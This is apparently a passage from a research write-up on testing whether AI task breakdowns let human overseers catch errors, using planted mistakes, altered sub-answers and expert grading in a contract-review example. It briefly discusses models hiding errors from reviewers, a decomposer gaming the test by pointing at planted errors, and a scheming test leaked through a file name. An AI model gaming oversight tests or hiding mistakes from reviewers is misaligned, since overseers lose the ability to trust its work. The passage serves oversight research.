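A developer can test whether a breakdown is checkable by planting errors to see whether overseers catch them, changing a sub-answer to see whether the final answer changes accordingly, or having experts grade what non-experts accepted. Nobody has run these tests on the three contract breakdowns, so the table shows the results one would expect.

| Test | Clause by clause | Limits, exceptions, definitions, triggers | Summary, then verdict |
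| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistake planted in a sub-answer: do overseers find it? | yes | yes | only by reading the whole contract |
| Trap planted in the contract, final answer "no harm": do overseers notice? | no | yes | no |
| Sub-answer changed: does the final answer follow? | yes | yes | perhaps not, as the solver can reread the contract |
| Experts grade accepted answers: how many are wrong? | many | few | depends on the solver |

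**Planted errors.** The first two rows show that the test's result depends on where the developer puts the error. If the developer changes the sub-answer on clause 12 from "harmful" to "harmless", an overseer who rereads clause 12 will probably notice, and the clause-by-clause list will look very easy to check. The test has to include cases where every sub-answer is right as worded but the whole answer is wrong. The developer can create these cases by adding an interaction between clauses to the contract or by deleting a necessary subtask from the breakdown.

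The developer should also mix in correct answers, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. A reasonable score is the share of wrong answers rejected minus the share of right answers rejected. Reliably distinguishing a breakdown method that exposes 60% of errors from one that exposes 80% would take about 80 planted errors per method.

The main weakness of planted errors is that they resemble what the person planting them can imagine. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that training on human approval leaves a model with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that some of its mistakes won't resemble human ones. Its example is an AI doing research that puts a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. The paper proposes having one team prompt a model to hide errors in a collection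 of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would produce errors that are harder to find than those people are likely to invent, but not necessarily the ones a model makes by accident.

Of the three tests, this one could most directly become a training signal, because it rewards a decomposer for making wrong answers easy to catch. The sneaky role in Kirchner and colleagues' game could supply convincing wrong answers. As with assistive value, a model would have to predict which errors people catch, and its predictions would need regular checks against real people. The decomposer also must not be told which answers contain planted errors. Otherwise it could learn to point at those errors, which would score well but wouldn't help people catch errors the decomposer had missed.

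**Changed sub-answers.** This test checks whether the final answer depends on the parts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) used a version of it, cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting a mistake into it, then checking whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the written reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Labiad and colleagues later ran a similar check by swapping hints, and Hussain and colleagues did so by measuring word overlap.

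For the contract, a developer could change $a_3$ to say that late payment is not a Service Event and run the remaining steps again. If the final answer is still "harm", the solver may be ignoring $a_3$. But an unchanged answer can also be correct. When two thirds of a hundred studies support a conclusion, reversing one study shouldn't change it, and a test that required a change would penalise the stable breakdowns that debate needs. The developer should therefore apply the stated recombination rule to the changed sub-answers and compare the result with the final answer.

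The test takes little compute and needs no human judgement or right answer, so it would be easy to use as a reward. But it can't detect a missing question. In the clause-by-clause review, changing any "no" to "yes" changes the final answer to "harm", as the rule requires, so that breakdown would earn full marks. As the only reward, the test would favour short, mechanical rules that are easy to follow, whether or not they suit the task. It works better as a condition a breakdown must meet before another score counts.

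In an expert comparison, non-experts use the breakdown to accept or reject answers, and experts then grade the accepted ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends using tasks that only experts can judge. It also recommends research projects that finished after the model's training data ends, so that the result is known but the model hasn't seen it. Mai and colleagues suggest a similar comparison to test whether good parts lead to a good whole.

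The useful figure is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose non-experts accept 50 of 100 answers without a breakdown and 80 with one, and experts find that 10 of the 50 and 16 of the 80 are wrong. The breakdown raised acceptance by 30 points, but 20% of the accepted answers are wrong in both cases, so people's acceptance is no more reliable. Experts should also grade some rejected answers, since a breakdown can mislead people into rejecting good work.

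Unlike a test with planted errors, this one uses mistakes the model actually makes. It misses any mistake that the experts share with the non-experts, and it can't be used on tasks that no expert can judge. Experts are also too expensive to grade every training example, and if their grades became the reward, the decomposer would learn to satisfy the experts instead. But they could grade a small random sample throughout training, and the developer could stop training or change the reward when the share of accepted answers that were wrong began to rise.
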